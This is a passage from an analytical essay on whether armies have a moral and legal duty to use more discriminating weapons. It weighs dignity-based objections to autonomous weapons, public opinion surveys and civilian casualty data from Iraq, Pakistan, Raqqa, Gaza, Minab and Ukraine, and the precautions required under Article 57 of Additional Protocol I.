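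The loss also depends on how long the weapon is beyond recall. A bomber crew can change its mind until it releases the bomb, and a mortar shell is beyond anyone's control for about a minute at most. If a weapon circles on its own for six hours, the people who sent it have much longer in which they may change their minds but be unable to stop it. Leveringhaus's argument therefore supports short missions and a way to recall the weapon, as well as human crews.

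### Mines, mortars and missiles

Older weapons cause problems for nearly all of these arguments. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and the person who laid it may be miles away or dead. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates may know nothing about the people there. If such killing can be respectful enough, it isn't obvious why killing with an autonomous weapon can't be. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these forms of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does.

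That conclusion is hasty, because some acts can be more disrespectful than others. Someone could hold that shelling an unseen enemy is somewhat disrespectful and that sending a robot is more so. But if they accept artillery to win a just war, they already think winning can outweigh some disrespect. They would need to explain why saving 50 civilians couldn't outweigh a little more disrespect.

Many people think landmines are wrong, but one of the main complaints about them is that they can't tell a soldier from a child. An autonomous weapon that could do so reliably wouldn't have that flaw, so opposition to mines doesn't clearly support the critics' objection.

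Jenkins and Purves object that a ban on weapons that fail to respect those they kill would also have to cover cruise missiles and long-range artillery. Armies would then have to fight at close quarters, which they think would make war far deadlier. Brand replies that artillery isn't the main reason wars have become less deadly, and cites a study that credits smaller-scale fighting and better health care. That may be true, but it doesn't show that giving up artillery would be harmless. Precise weapons could still save lives in particular strikes, even if wars have become less deadly mostly for other reasons.

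### What the public objects to

Sparrow's argument depends on what most people think killing by robots expresses, so surveys are relevant to it. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 poll of 18,795 people, of whom 22 per cent supported the weapons. Those figures don't show whether people object on principle or because they expect the weapons to make mistakes.

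The political scientist Charli Carpenter had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz repeated a version of her question but asked some people to assume that the weapons would protect US troops and work better than the alternatives. Opposition fell, and he concluded that it depended on context. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that he had primed people to approve. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he wanted to know how opposition would respond to arguments likely to come up in political debate. His question is more useful here because the duty exists only if the weapons work well, although protecting troops is different from sparing civilians.

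For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. Respondents chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a strike near civilians, on a suspected training camp in a village. When they had no information about the risk of mistakes, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone.

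Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous one. Telling them instead that the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to make such mistakes raised those doubled odds another tenfold. These odds imply support of about 13 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, up from 7 per cent, but the conversion is rough because the analysis also adjusted for factors such as age and politics. A larger advantage made no significant further difference, so a sizeable minority still rejected the autonomous drone.

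A month later, the researchers also looked for principled objections by asking 836 of the same people about dignity, including whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They found limited evidence that people more concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the autonomous drone. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target, on average, at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. But even people who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so expected mistakes don't explain all of the aversion to the autonomous one.

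*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of mistakes changed opinions in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

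These experiments are a problem for Sparrow. If most people would choose the robot once they knew it spared civilians, they can't think that using it expresses a contempt that nothing could excuse. He could reply that Americans choosing a drone for a Nigerian village are not the people it would attack, and that the villagers' views matter too. That is fair, but then the general surveys he relies on are also inadequate evidence for his own argument.

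*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. In January 2026, 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

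The survey also measured principled opposition by asking, for example, whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Such opposition was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together, with a standardised coefficient of −0.02. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, at −0.17, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support much more strongly, at 0.74. Jungherr and colleagues note that principled opposition would probably have mattered more if they had described an attacking weapon. They didn't vary how many civilians the system would spare, so we can't tell from their results how many people would keep their principled objections if doing so meant that 50 more civilians died.

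### Soldiers' complaints and civilians' lives

Several of these arguments mainly concern enemy soldiers, whereas the duty to use discriminating weapons protects civilians. The arguments also differ on whether saving lives could justify using the weapon.

| Argument | Who has most reason to complain | Can lives saved outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (Asaro) | Anyone the weapon kills | No |
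| Respect (Sparrow) | Enemy soldiers | Sparrow thinks it justifies a ban, but admits that its basis in convention makes it weaker than critics might like |
| Right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | Anyone the machine decides to kill | They ask for a high standard but don't say how many lives would meet it |
| Agreement between soldiers (Skerker and colleagues) | Enemy soldiers and, by extension, civilians | They take no position |
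| Human agency (Leveringhaus) | Enemy soldiers, who lose a chance of mercy but have no right to it | Yes |
| Dignity (Heyns) | Anyone the weapon kills, especially those it selects | Not on the usual view of dignity |
| Reciprocity (Brand) | Soldiers and civilians alike | No, though Brand has some sympathy for the other side |

Suppose the 100 strikes kill 300 enemy soldiers whichever weapon the army uses. The soldiers can complain about how B kills them, but A would have killed them too. The 50 additional civilians whom A kills would have lived if the army had used B. Avoiding a wrong to the soldiers could justify those deaths only if the wrong were very serious.

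An absolutist will answer that saving lives can't justify a wrong of this kind, just as an army may not torture a prisoner to save 50 people. But torture does something terrible to the prisoner, whereas B's missile may kill a soldier in exactly the same way as A's. The army would also be killing the 50 civilians itself, not merely failing to rescue them. People who believe in strict limits on what armies may do usually count the ban on killing innocent people unnecessarily among the strictest, and in this example that limit favours B.

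Brand points to evidence that a change in strategy can also greatly reduce casualties. An army should make such changes, but it would still have to choose between weapons. If a better strategy halved the deaths from both, A would kill 40 civilians and B would kill 15, so using A would still kill 25 more people.

A critic can also consistently say that the army should use neither weapon. If the army could give up the strikes without much loss, the critic may well be right, and the soldiers' complaint strengthens the case. But if the army needs the strikes to stop a massacre and has only A and B available, it should use B.

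The objections matter more when the civilian death tolls are close. If B also killed 80 civilians, Erich Riesen's case for deploying it would rest on its benefits to the army's own soldiers, and civilians would gain nothing to make up for the loss of human judgment and mercy.

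## Whether more discriminating weapons have spared civilians

In the examples so far, the army makes 100 strikes whichever weapon it has, so the weapon that kills fewer civilians per strike also kills fewer in total. But a more discriminating weapon may lead a real army to change how often it strikes and what it targets.

### The break-even point

If a strike kills 0.8 civilians on average with weapon A and 0.3 with weapon B, an army that switches from A to B reduces total civilian deaths only when it makes fewer than about 2.7 times as many strikes. An army that made 100 strikes with A would kill 80 civilians, while with B it would kill 60 in 200 strikes and 120 in 400.

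The army reaches the break-even point sooner if it also starts choosing targets closer to civilians. If owning B leads the army to strike only in towns, instead of in both towns and open country, B's average rises from 0.3 to 0.55, although the weapon is the same. About 45 per cent more strikes would then cancel the benefit.

Researchers need to measure harm per strike, the number of strikes and the choice of targets separately. A low figure for deaths per strike may mean that the weapon spares civilians, or only that the army used it where few civilians live. A high total death toll doesn't prove that the additional strikes were wrong, since some of them may have stopped attacks that would have killed more people. Accuracy can also reduce the amount of bombing, because one guided bomb may destroy a target that would otherwise take dozens of unguided ones.

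### Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999

Only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed 2,500 to 3,000 Iraqi civilians, and the demographer Beth Daponte put civilian deaths from the war's direct effects at about 3,500. Both figures are low for six weeks of heavy bombing. A single raid on a city in the Second World War could kill ten times as many people, but those raids often targeted the city itself, so better weapons account for only part of the difference.

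Bombs that hit their intended target can still kill many civilians. On 13 February 1991, two laser-guided bombs went through the roof of a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians. American planners had believed the shelter was a military command post.

Guided bombs also helped to wreck Iraq's power stations, and without electricity the country could not pump clean water or treat sewage. Daponte estimated that the war's effects on health led to about 111,000 further deaths. That figure is much less certain than the count of people killed by bombs, because sanctions and the uprisings after the war also did great damage. But even if the bombing caused only a tenth of those deaths, it killed more civilians by damaging services than by blast.

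In Kosovo, where about 35 per cent of the munitions were guided, Human Rights Watch counted roughly 500 civilian deaths. The Yugoslav government claimed between 1,200 and 5,000. NATO used around 25,000 bombs and missiles, or about 50 for each civilian killed on the lower count. The coalition in the 1991 Gulf War used well over 200,000, or about 80 for each civilian killed. The campaign with the larger share of guided weapons therefore killed more civilians per bomb. This is probably because most of the bombs in 1991 fell on troops in the desert, while many of NATO's targets were bridges, factories and offices in towns.

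During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building, an error similar to the one at Amiriyah. More accurate bombs would not have spared the embassy, because they would have hit it more reliably. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) discusses the strike as an example of misidentification.

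### Drones over Pakistan and Afghanistan

The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan is a better test, because the weapon stayed much the same while the number of strikes rose and fell. Gross reports figures from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Year | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Civilians per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
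| 2008 | 36 | 223 | 28 | 0.78 |
| 2009 | 54 | 387 | 70 | 1.30 |
| 2010 | 122 | 788 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 2011 | 73 | 420 | 62 | 0.85 |
| 2012 | 48 | 268 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2013 | 27 | 145 | 4 or 5 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

On these figures, strikes more than doubled from 2009 to 2010 while civilian deaths fell by three-quarters. The following year, strikes fell sharply, but almost four times as many civilians died. Much of that increase probably came from one attack in March 2011, which killed about 40 people at a gathering of tribal elders in Datta Khel. Civilian deaths per strike rose about sixfold that year because of who was targeted and who was nearby, not because the drones had become less accurate.

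The CIA often targeted people less senior than the commanders whom officials cited when defending the programme. From 2008 it also attacked people whose names it didn't know, because their behaviour resembled that of militants. Gross cites an estimate by the analysts Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann that only one strike in seven killed a militant leader.

The counts are disputed. In an earlier report, from February 2010, Bergen and Tiedemann put civilian deaths at 175 in 2008 and 120 in 2009. By those figures, civilian deaths per strike fell by more than half, from 4.9 to 2.2, whereas by the table's figures they rose by two-thirds. But for the years before 2008, the earlier report's count was lower than the later one, with nine civilian deaths from 2004 to 2007, compared with about 106 in 2006 and 2007 alone. For 2010, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London counted at least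 89 civilian deaths, compared with 16 in the table.

Such gaps are hard to close because reporters could rarely reach the strike sites, and a dead man with a rifle may or may not have been a fighter. Official figures are no more reliable. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US government counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them.

Larry Lewis, an analyst with access to classified military data, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. One possible explanation he offered was that the pilots of crewed aircraft had more training in avoiding civilian harm. His finding contrasts with the figures Bradley Strawser had relied on, in which drones killed far fewer civilians for each combatant killed than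 conventional forces did.

Lewis's result doesn't prove that drones are worse weapons, because commanders may have given them the harder targets. Outsiders can't check this while the data remain secret. But if training does explain much of the gap, an army that bought drones and neglected to train their crews would have made civilians less safe, even though drones with trained crews could have made them safer.

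### Mosul and Raqqa

On 17 March 2017, during the battle for Mosul in Iraq, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State (IS) snipers. By the US military's own count, more than 100 civilians died. Its investigators blamed explosives they said IS had put in the building, but local people disputed this. The bomb landed where the crew aimed it, but the people who approved the strike didn't know that the building was full of families.

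From June to October that year, the same US-led coalition helped drive IS out of Raqqa in Syria. Amnesty International found that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians there, a count that *A Changing Standard of Feasibility* (Flanagan, 2021) cites. When Amnesty published the count in 2019, the coalition had acknowledged 159 civilian deaths. The coalition's commander had said that nobody could find a more precise air campaign in the history of war.

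Both claims could be true. A campaign can use the most accurate bombs ever and still kill many people if it drops thousands of them on a city whose inhabitants can't leave. Flanagan describes how IS mined the ways out and forced civilians to stay as shields. Some of the weapons were also imprecise. According to Amnesty, US forces fired about 30,000 artillery rounds into the city, and ordinary shells can miss by 100 metres or more.

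The coalition would very likely have killed more civilians in Raqqa with unguided bombs alone. That is a good reason to have used guided ones, but much still depended on how the coalition used them. Flanagan complains that the coalition had already seen in west Mosul what IS did with civilians, and still didn't change how it assessed its strikes. After weeks of bombing, a house may look empty from the air because the people in it are hiding indoors. An army that has learned this can watch for longer, use smaller weapons, or decide that killing two snipers doesn't justify destroying a building.

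### Software that finds targets in Gaza

Intelligence work used to limit how many targets an air force could attack, but software can remove much of that limit. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day.

Lavender, a program that Yuval Abraham described in 2024, reportedly proposed people rather than buildings as targets. According to Wolf's summary of that account, it scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when the person reached home, and an attack on the home followed. Wolf stresses that the facts of this account are disputed. The Israeli military has said that it does not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender is only a database for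 cross-checking intelligence.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time in a sample check, and that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They also said that the army used unguided bombs on junior militants to save expensive guided bombs for more important targets.

If those figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. Wolf notes more generally that the same number of operators can process fewer targets when they have more time to review each one.

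Most of the harm in this account comes from human decisions. People set the threshold and the limit of 15 or 20 deaths, and chose to attack men at home, where their families were. An army with perfect software and those same rules could still kill enormous numbers of civilians. But the software may have made the rules much deadlier, because a permissive limit does less damage when analysts can find only 50 targets a year. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) criticises the common assumption that such tools are fairly harmless because a human still decides.

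The Gaza health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, but its count doesn't separate fighters from civilians. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many died in attacks that software proposed, and nobody can say how Israel would have fought without the software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175.

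The cause of the mistake is fairly well established. A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were responsible and had probably relied on outdated data, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and others reported in March. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images described by Air Force Times show that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website.

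Later reports suggest that the military had several chances to notice that the site had changed. An intelligence analyst had recorded the changes years earlier, but the note got lost between systems that didn't share information, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

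AI's part is less clear. Senior officials said that Palantir's Maven Smart System software helped choose targets and weapons in the campaign. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. But the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final call, but he did not claim to have seen proof.

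Some accounts blame AI more than the evidence supports. The title of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, but the Bloomberg report it relays listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) says more carefully that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but helped to turn it into strikes very quickly, with fewer chances to check it.

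That explanation is plausible. If 1 in 100 entries in a target database is badly out of date, an army that attacks 50 of them has about a 40 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake. An army that attacks 1,000 should expect ten, unless it checks better than before. The old entry would have misled a human planner too, but a planner with an afternoon to spend on the site might have found the school's website, which one with only a few minutes would probably have missed.

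A more accurate missile would have hit the same school, because the fault was in the use of outdated intelligence, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats as a failure of precautions.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The Ukrainian side sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy whatever they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died, according to Small Wars Journal. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy says in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The quadcopters had no video link, and no one could intervene.

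A drone with those instructions isn't discriminating in itself, since it would attack a farmer or a man with his hands up. The only safeguard was that the people who launched it believed there were no civilians in the area. The story also comes from a manufacturer who wants Ukraine to lift its ban on full autonomy at the final stage of an attack, and his company has not repeated the test.

There is more detailed evidence about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage of drones of this type. The group of about six drones that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. Each of the two drones that reporters examined held a small Nvidia computer. The experts said that one computer, which was not encrypted, contained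 images of the terrain and code for recognising certain kinds of target. An operator apparently sent the drones to a petrol station, and each then searched on its own for something like a propane tank.

The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the experts work for one side in the war. Still, a drone with no antenna can't have had a pilot at the end of its flight, so the evidence that the drone was autonomous is strong.

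It is much less clear that the drone's choice of target caused the deaths. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached the propane tanks at a petrol station in a city. If it had flown perfectly, it would have blown up the tanks, which could have killed more people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) observes that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim, but they also chose the petrol station.

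Five deaths in two incidents can't show whether autonomous drones kill more or fewer civilians than piloted ones. That would require knowing how many autonomous drones each side has launched and what happened to them. Meduza reports that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, with no reported deaths. Jamming stops many piloted drones, but a drone without a radio link can get through, so some of these attacks, possibly including the one at the petrol station, would not otherwise have happened.

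### How precision could raise the toll

The philosopher Henry Shue has argued that accurate bombs encouraged a "new permissiveness" about targets. When bombing a power station meant levelling the district around it, planners had an obvious reason not to do it. Once they could hit just the turbines, power stations that also served hospitals and waterworks started to look like acceptable targets. If such a strike kills two workers and 200 people later die from dirty water, a tally of deaths per strike will include only the two workers.

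Iraq in 1991 fits this argument well, though governments bombed power stations and dams long before they had guided weapons. Shue argues that accuracy removed one of the reasons for restraint. It could likewise weaken any limit that depends on expected deaths. If an army's rules allow a strike when it will probably kill no more than five civilians, a weapon that halves the deaths lets the army strike targets where the old weapon would probably have killed eight or nine. The army can then follow its rules and still kill as many civilians per strike as before.

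Strikes may also become more frequent because they become easier to carry out. The United States made ten drone strikes in Pakistan in the four years to 2007 and 122 in 2010 alone. Probably no president would have sent crewed bombers there that often. But drones weren't the only cause. The war in Afghanistan was also growing, and the number of strikes fell to 27 by 2013 even though the CIA still had the drones.

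More discriminating weapons could affect civilians most by changing whether wars begin. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini distinguish narrow arguments about consequences, which cover deaths on a particular battlefield, from wide ones, which include effects on peace between states. They accept that autonomous weapons might do well on the narrow test but expect them to do badly on the wide one, because a government that risks few of its own soldiers has less reason to avoid fighting, and machines that react to each other at high speed could turn an incident into a war.

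The historian Samuel Moyn contends in *Humane* (2021) that Americans after 2001 argued so much about whether their wars were fought humanely that they largely stopped arguing about whether to fight them. He thinks more humane methods made an endless war easier to tolerate. If he is right, the deaths that precision prevented in each year of the war have to be weighed against the deaths in the additional years.

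Moyn's evidence comes from one country's history, which can't show what would have happened with cruder weapons. The United States fought for years in Vietnam with mostly unguided bombs, and more than 58,000 Americans died. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite losing huge numbers of soldiers. Governments start and continue wars even when their own soldiers are at risk. Moyn's argument is more convincing for small operations that voters hardly notice, like the strikes in Pakistan, than for invasions.

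### Whether limited force can replace war

Nathan Wood responds to the worry that more discriminating weapons make wars easier to start by arguing that limited force can also replace war. A government that can destroy a weapons factory with a few accurate strikes may not need to invade. In that case, a lower threshold for using force could leave fewer people dead.

If more discriminating weapons lead a state to carry out more limited strikes, whether they spare civilians overall depends on how many wars those strikes prevent. A state might have a 20 per cent chance of fighting a war in the next ten years that would kill 10,000 civilians, an expected toll of 2,000. Suppose its new weapons lead to limited strikes that kill 50 civilians a year, or 500 over the decade. If the strikes reduce the chance of war to 10 per cent, the expected toll falls to 1,500, but if they reduce it only to 16 per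 cent, the toll rises to 2,100. Limited strikes can also provoke the war they were meant to avoid, which would make the toll far higher.

Pakistan is a doubtful example of drone strikes replacing more destructive warfare. The United States was not planning to invade, so the strikes did not replace an American ground war. They may have replaced some operations by the Pakistani army, whose campaigns displaced very large numbers of people. Defenders of drones have a stronger case when they make that comparison, though the army carried out major operations anyway.

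Moyn's argument also faces a moral objection. If humane weapons make war too easy to tolerate, crueller ones might make it harder, but no army could justify using a cruder bomb for that reason. People near the target would die so that voters at home would be shocked. They have the same claim to the better bomb as anyone else, and a political effect that may never come isn't a good enough reason to kill them. So Moyn's argument has little force against using a weapon an army already has in a strike it has good reason to make. It has much more force when a government is deciding what to develop, because nobody is in the weapon's path yet and the government can still change its plans.

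### The weapon and the rules on its use

If a commander must make a particular strike, and weapon B would kill fewer people than weapon A at a reasonable cost, she should use B. This is true even if her army makes too many strikes, because an earlier strike that should not have happened doesn't justify making this one deadlier.

The number of civilians a weapon kills depends partly on how it is used. The drones over Pakistan killed about six times as many civilians per strike in one year as in the year before. A government deciding whether to buy a more discriminating weapon therefore has to ask who will approve the strikes and what they will count as a target. If it buys the weapon without tightening its limits on civilian harm, it may strike more targets without killing fewer civilians.

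The duty to buy a more discriminating weapon is best understood as a duty to adopt it together with rules that preserve its benefit. When a weapon halves the expected deaths from a strike, the army should lower the number it is willing to accept. It should give each entry in a target database a date after which nobody may use it without a fresh check, a rule that might have saved the children in Minab. It should not let software produce targets faster than people can examine them. It should also count the dead after its strikes by a method that outsiders can inspect, since the rival figures for Pakistan differ on whether the drones were getting safer in 2009.

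A reluctant army could abuse this by putting off buying B for years, saying that its rules weren't ready, while it went on using A. But the army can write the rules itself, at little cost compared with the weapon, so the excuse should not last long. The harder case is an army that can write such rules but plainly won't keep them. Other governments then have good reason not to sell it weapons that would let it strike more often, but its own officers should still choose the more discriminating of the weapons it already has.

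The rules would also need to cover the decision to fight, which no targeting manual controls. A parliament could require a vote before a campaign of drone strikes, as it might before sending troops, and another vote every year the campaign continues. This would not stop a determined government, but it would make it harder for a government to choose war because strikes cost little, without anyone having to defend that choice.

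## What the law requires, and on whom the duty would fall

Treaty law already contains part of a duty to use discriminating weapons. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, regulates attacks in wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but both broadly accept its main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

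### Choosing means and methods

Article 57 of the Protocol lists the precautions an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military,
- "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack", so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and
- not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive.

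Attackers must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

"Means" are weapons and "methods" are tactics, so an army can do a lot to comply without buying anything. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives examples from two wars in Iraq. In 1991, pilots were advised to attack city bridges lengthwise, in the hope that any bombs that missed would fall in the river. In 2003, American forces tried to bomb urban areas at night, when people had left the streets.

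Several states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) quotes the British military manual's list of factors a commander should consider, which includes the urgency of the attack, the accuracy and blast radius of the available weapons, the weather, how close civilians are, and the risk to the commander's own troops.

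Some lawyers would also count the risk to troops when deciding whether civilian harm is proportionate. Sassòli and Quintin object that an army could protect its pilots better by not attacking at all. They count this risk only in deciding which precautions are feasible, and they endorse a test from the military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers. His test covers cases where a pilot can't identify a target properly without flying dangerously low, and failing to identify it would put civilians in real danger. If the target isn't worth the risk to the pilot, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger, the pilot should call off the attack rather than bomb without identifying the target.

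### A duty to use, but not to buy

Article 57 covers the choices an attacker actually has, so most lawyers conclude that states need not own guided weapons. Quéguiner holds that no state has to buy them, even if it can afford to, but that an army that has them must use them when practically possible. Markham and Schmitt agree in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2013), and describe the battlefield as "come as you are".

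The duty to use guided weapons is more controversial. When Quéguiner was writing, most legal scholars left the choice of weapon to the attacker, as long as the harm was proportionate. But if proportionality were the only test, the separate rule on means and methods would be pointless. Under a 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare, armies have no specific obligation to use guided weapons, but sometimes can't meet their other obligations without them. The lack of a specific obligation makes little practical difference in a town, because a commander who has both guided and unguided bombs needs a good reason to choose the unguided ones.

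In 2000, after the Kosovo war, Stuart Belt claimed in the Naval Law Review that a stricter customary rule was emerging, which would require guided munitions in urban areas. A customary rule needs states to follow a practice consistently and to believe that the law requires it. By Markham and Schmitt's figures, the share of American strikes using guided weapons rose from under a tenth in 1991 to about two-thirds in 2003. But air forces have strong military reasons to prefer accurate bombs, so the trend doesn't show that they felt legally obliged to use them. Markham and Schmitt reject Belt's rule because they think the right choice of weapon always depends on the circumstances.

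Markham and Schmitt think that standards will rise, though. Half the bombs from an American B-17 in the Second World War could be expected to miss by more than 3,300 feet. They say that bombing this inaccurate would count as indiscriminate today, and that using unguided bombs at all may one day count too. If that happened, a state without guided bombs would have to buy some or give up bombing from the air. The law would then put nearly as much pressure on states to buy guided bombs as a duty to buy them would.

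### Gross's argument for drones

Oren Gross thinks the existing law can already support a duty to use drones. Gross concedes that no treaty contains such a duty and that states' practice is too thin to have created a customary one. He derives it from the law's basic principles instead:

1. Attackers must make a positive effort to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm is proportionate.
2. Drones can strike more accurately than the alternatives and with less danger to civilians.
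3. So an attacker who has drones should use them where they offer this advantage.

Larry Lewis found that American drone strikes in Afghanistan harmed civilians more often than strikes by crewed aircraft, which is a reason to doubt that the second premise holds generally. But Gross doesn't need it to hold everywhere. He wants lawyers to work out the duty case by case as they gain experience, instead of writing it into a treaty. He doesn't expect prosecutions at first, because nobody could know exactly what the duty required. Reports by organisations that monitor wars, and legal claims between states, would gradually clarify the duty.

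Gross also asks whether a duty to use drones must logically extend to buying and developing them. Legally, it need not, because Article 57 regulates how armies conduct operations, and a finance ministry's decision to leave drones out of its budget is not part of an operation. The moral argument for taking precautions in advance can apply to the ministry, but a legal duty to buy or develop drones would require a new rule.

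### Poor states and equal rules

Many states can't afford armed drones. Gross warns that if the law required drones, these states would have to give up fighting even in self-defence or, more likely, break the law. The problem is smaller for guided bombs. An American kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one costs $22,000, according to Markham and Schmitt. If the kit improved a bomb as much as weapon B improves on weapon A, 100 kits would cost $2.2 million and spare 50 people, or $44,000 per life. But a poor state may still lack the aircraft and surveillance it needs to identify what it is hitting.

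The law professor Gabriella Blum has examined whether obligations in war could vary with a state's capabilities. Under trade and environmental law, richer countries already accept heavier duties. According to Gross, Blum thinks states are unlikely to agree to a treaty that openly sets different rules for rich and poor armies. But lawyers can interpret words like "feasible" and "excessive" in light of what each army can do.

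The main objection to holding better-equipped states to a higher standard is that the law of war has always applied equally to all sides. Yoram Dinstein, who led the experts behind the 2009 manual, argues that such a standard would be discriminatory. Quéguiner answers that the law exists largely to protect civilians, and that an army that can take great care shouldn't be excused from doing so because its enemy can't.

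Equal rules don't always favour the poorer army, either. Suppose that two targets are each important enough to justify up to five civilian deaths, and that using B is feasible for any army that has it.

| Target | Expected deaths with A | Expected deaths with B | Army with only A | Army with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barracks | 8 | 3 | May not attack | May attack with B |
| Rocket launcher | 4 | 1 | May attack with A | Must use B |

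Both armies follow the same rules. The better-equipped army must take more care when attacking the rocket launcher, but it may also attack the barracks, which the other army may not. Sassòli and Quintin similarly call the burden on states with precise weapons a slight disadvantage that comes with many military advantages. Dinstein's objection would be stronger against a treaty that excused poor armies from a rule altogether.

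### States that choose not to buy

Under current law, a rich state's reasons for going without drones make no difference. Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the 2013 article, has elsewhere considered basing a duty to own guided weapons on a share of national income or defence spending. He doubts that states would accept a law that limited their control over their own budgets. A fixed share would also be a poor measure of a state's duty, since a country that only patrols its coast needs guided bombs much less than one that expects to fight in cities.

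The state's reasons matter more morally. A government that expects no war does nothing wrong by not preparing to limit civilian deaths when bombing towns. A government that objects to drones can use guided bombs from crewed aircraft, but its objection doesn't entitle it to use a weapon that kills more civilians.

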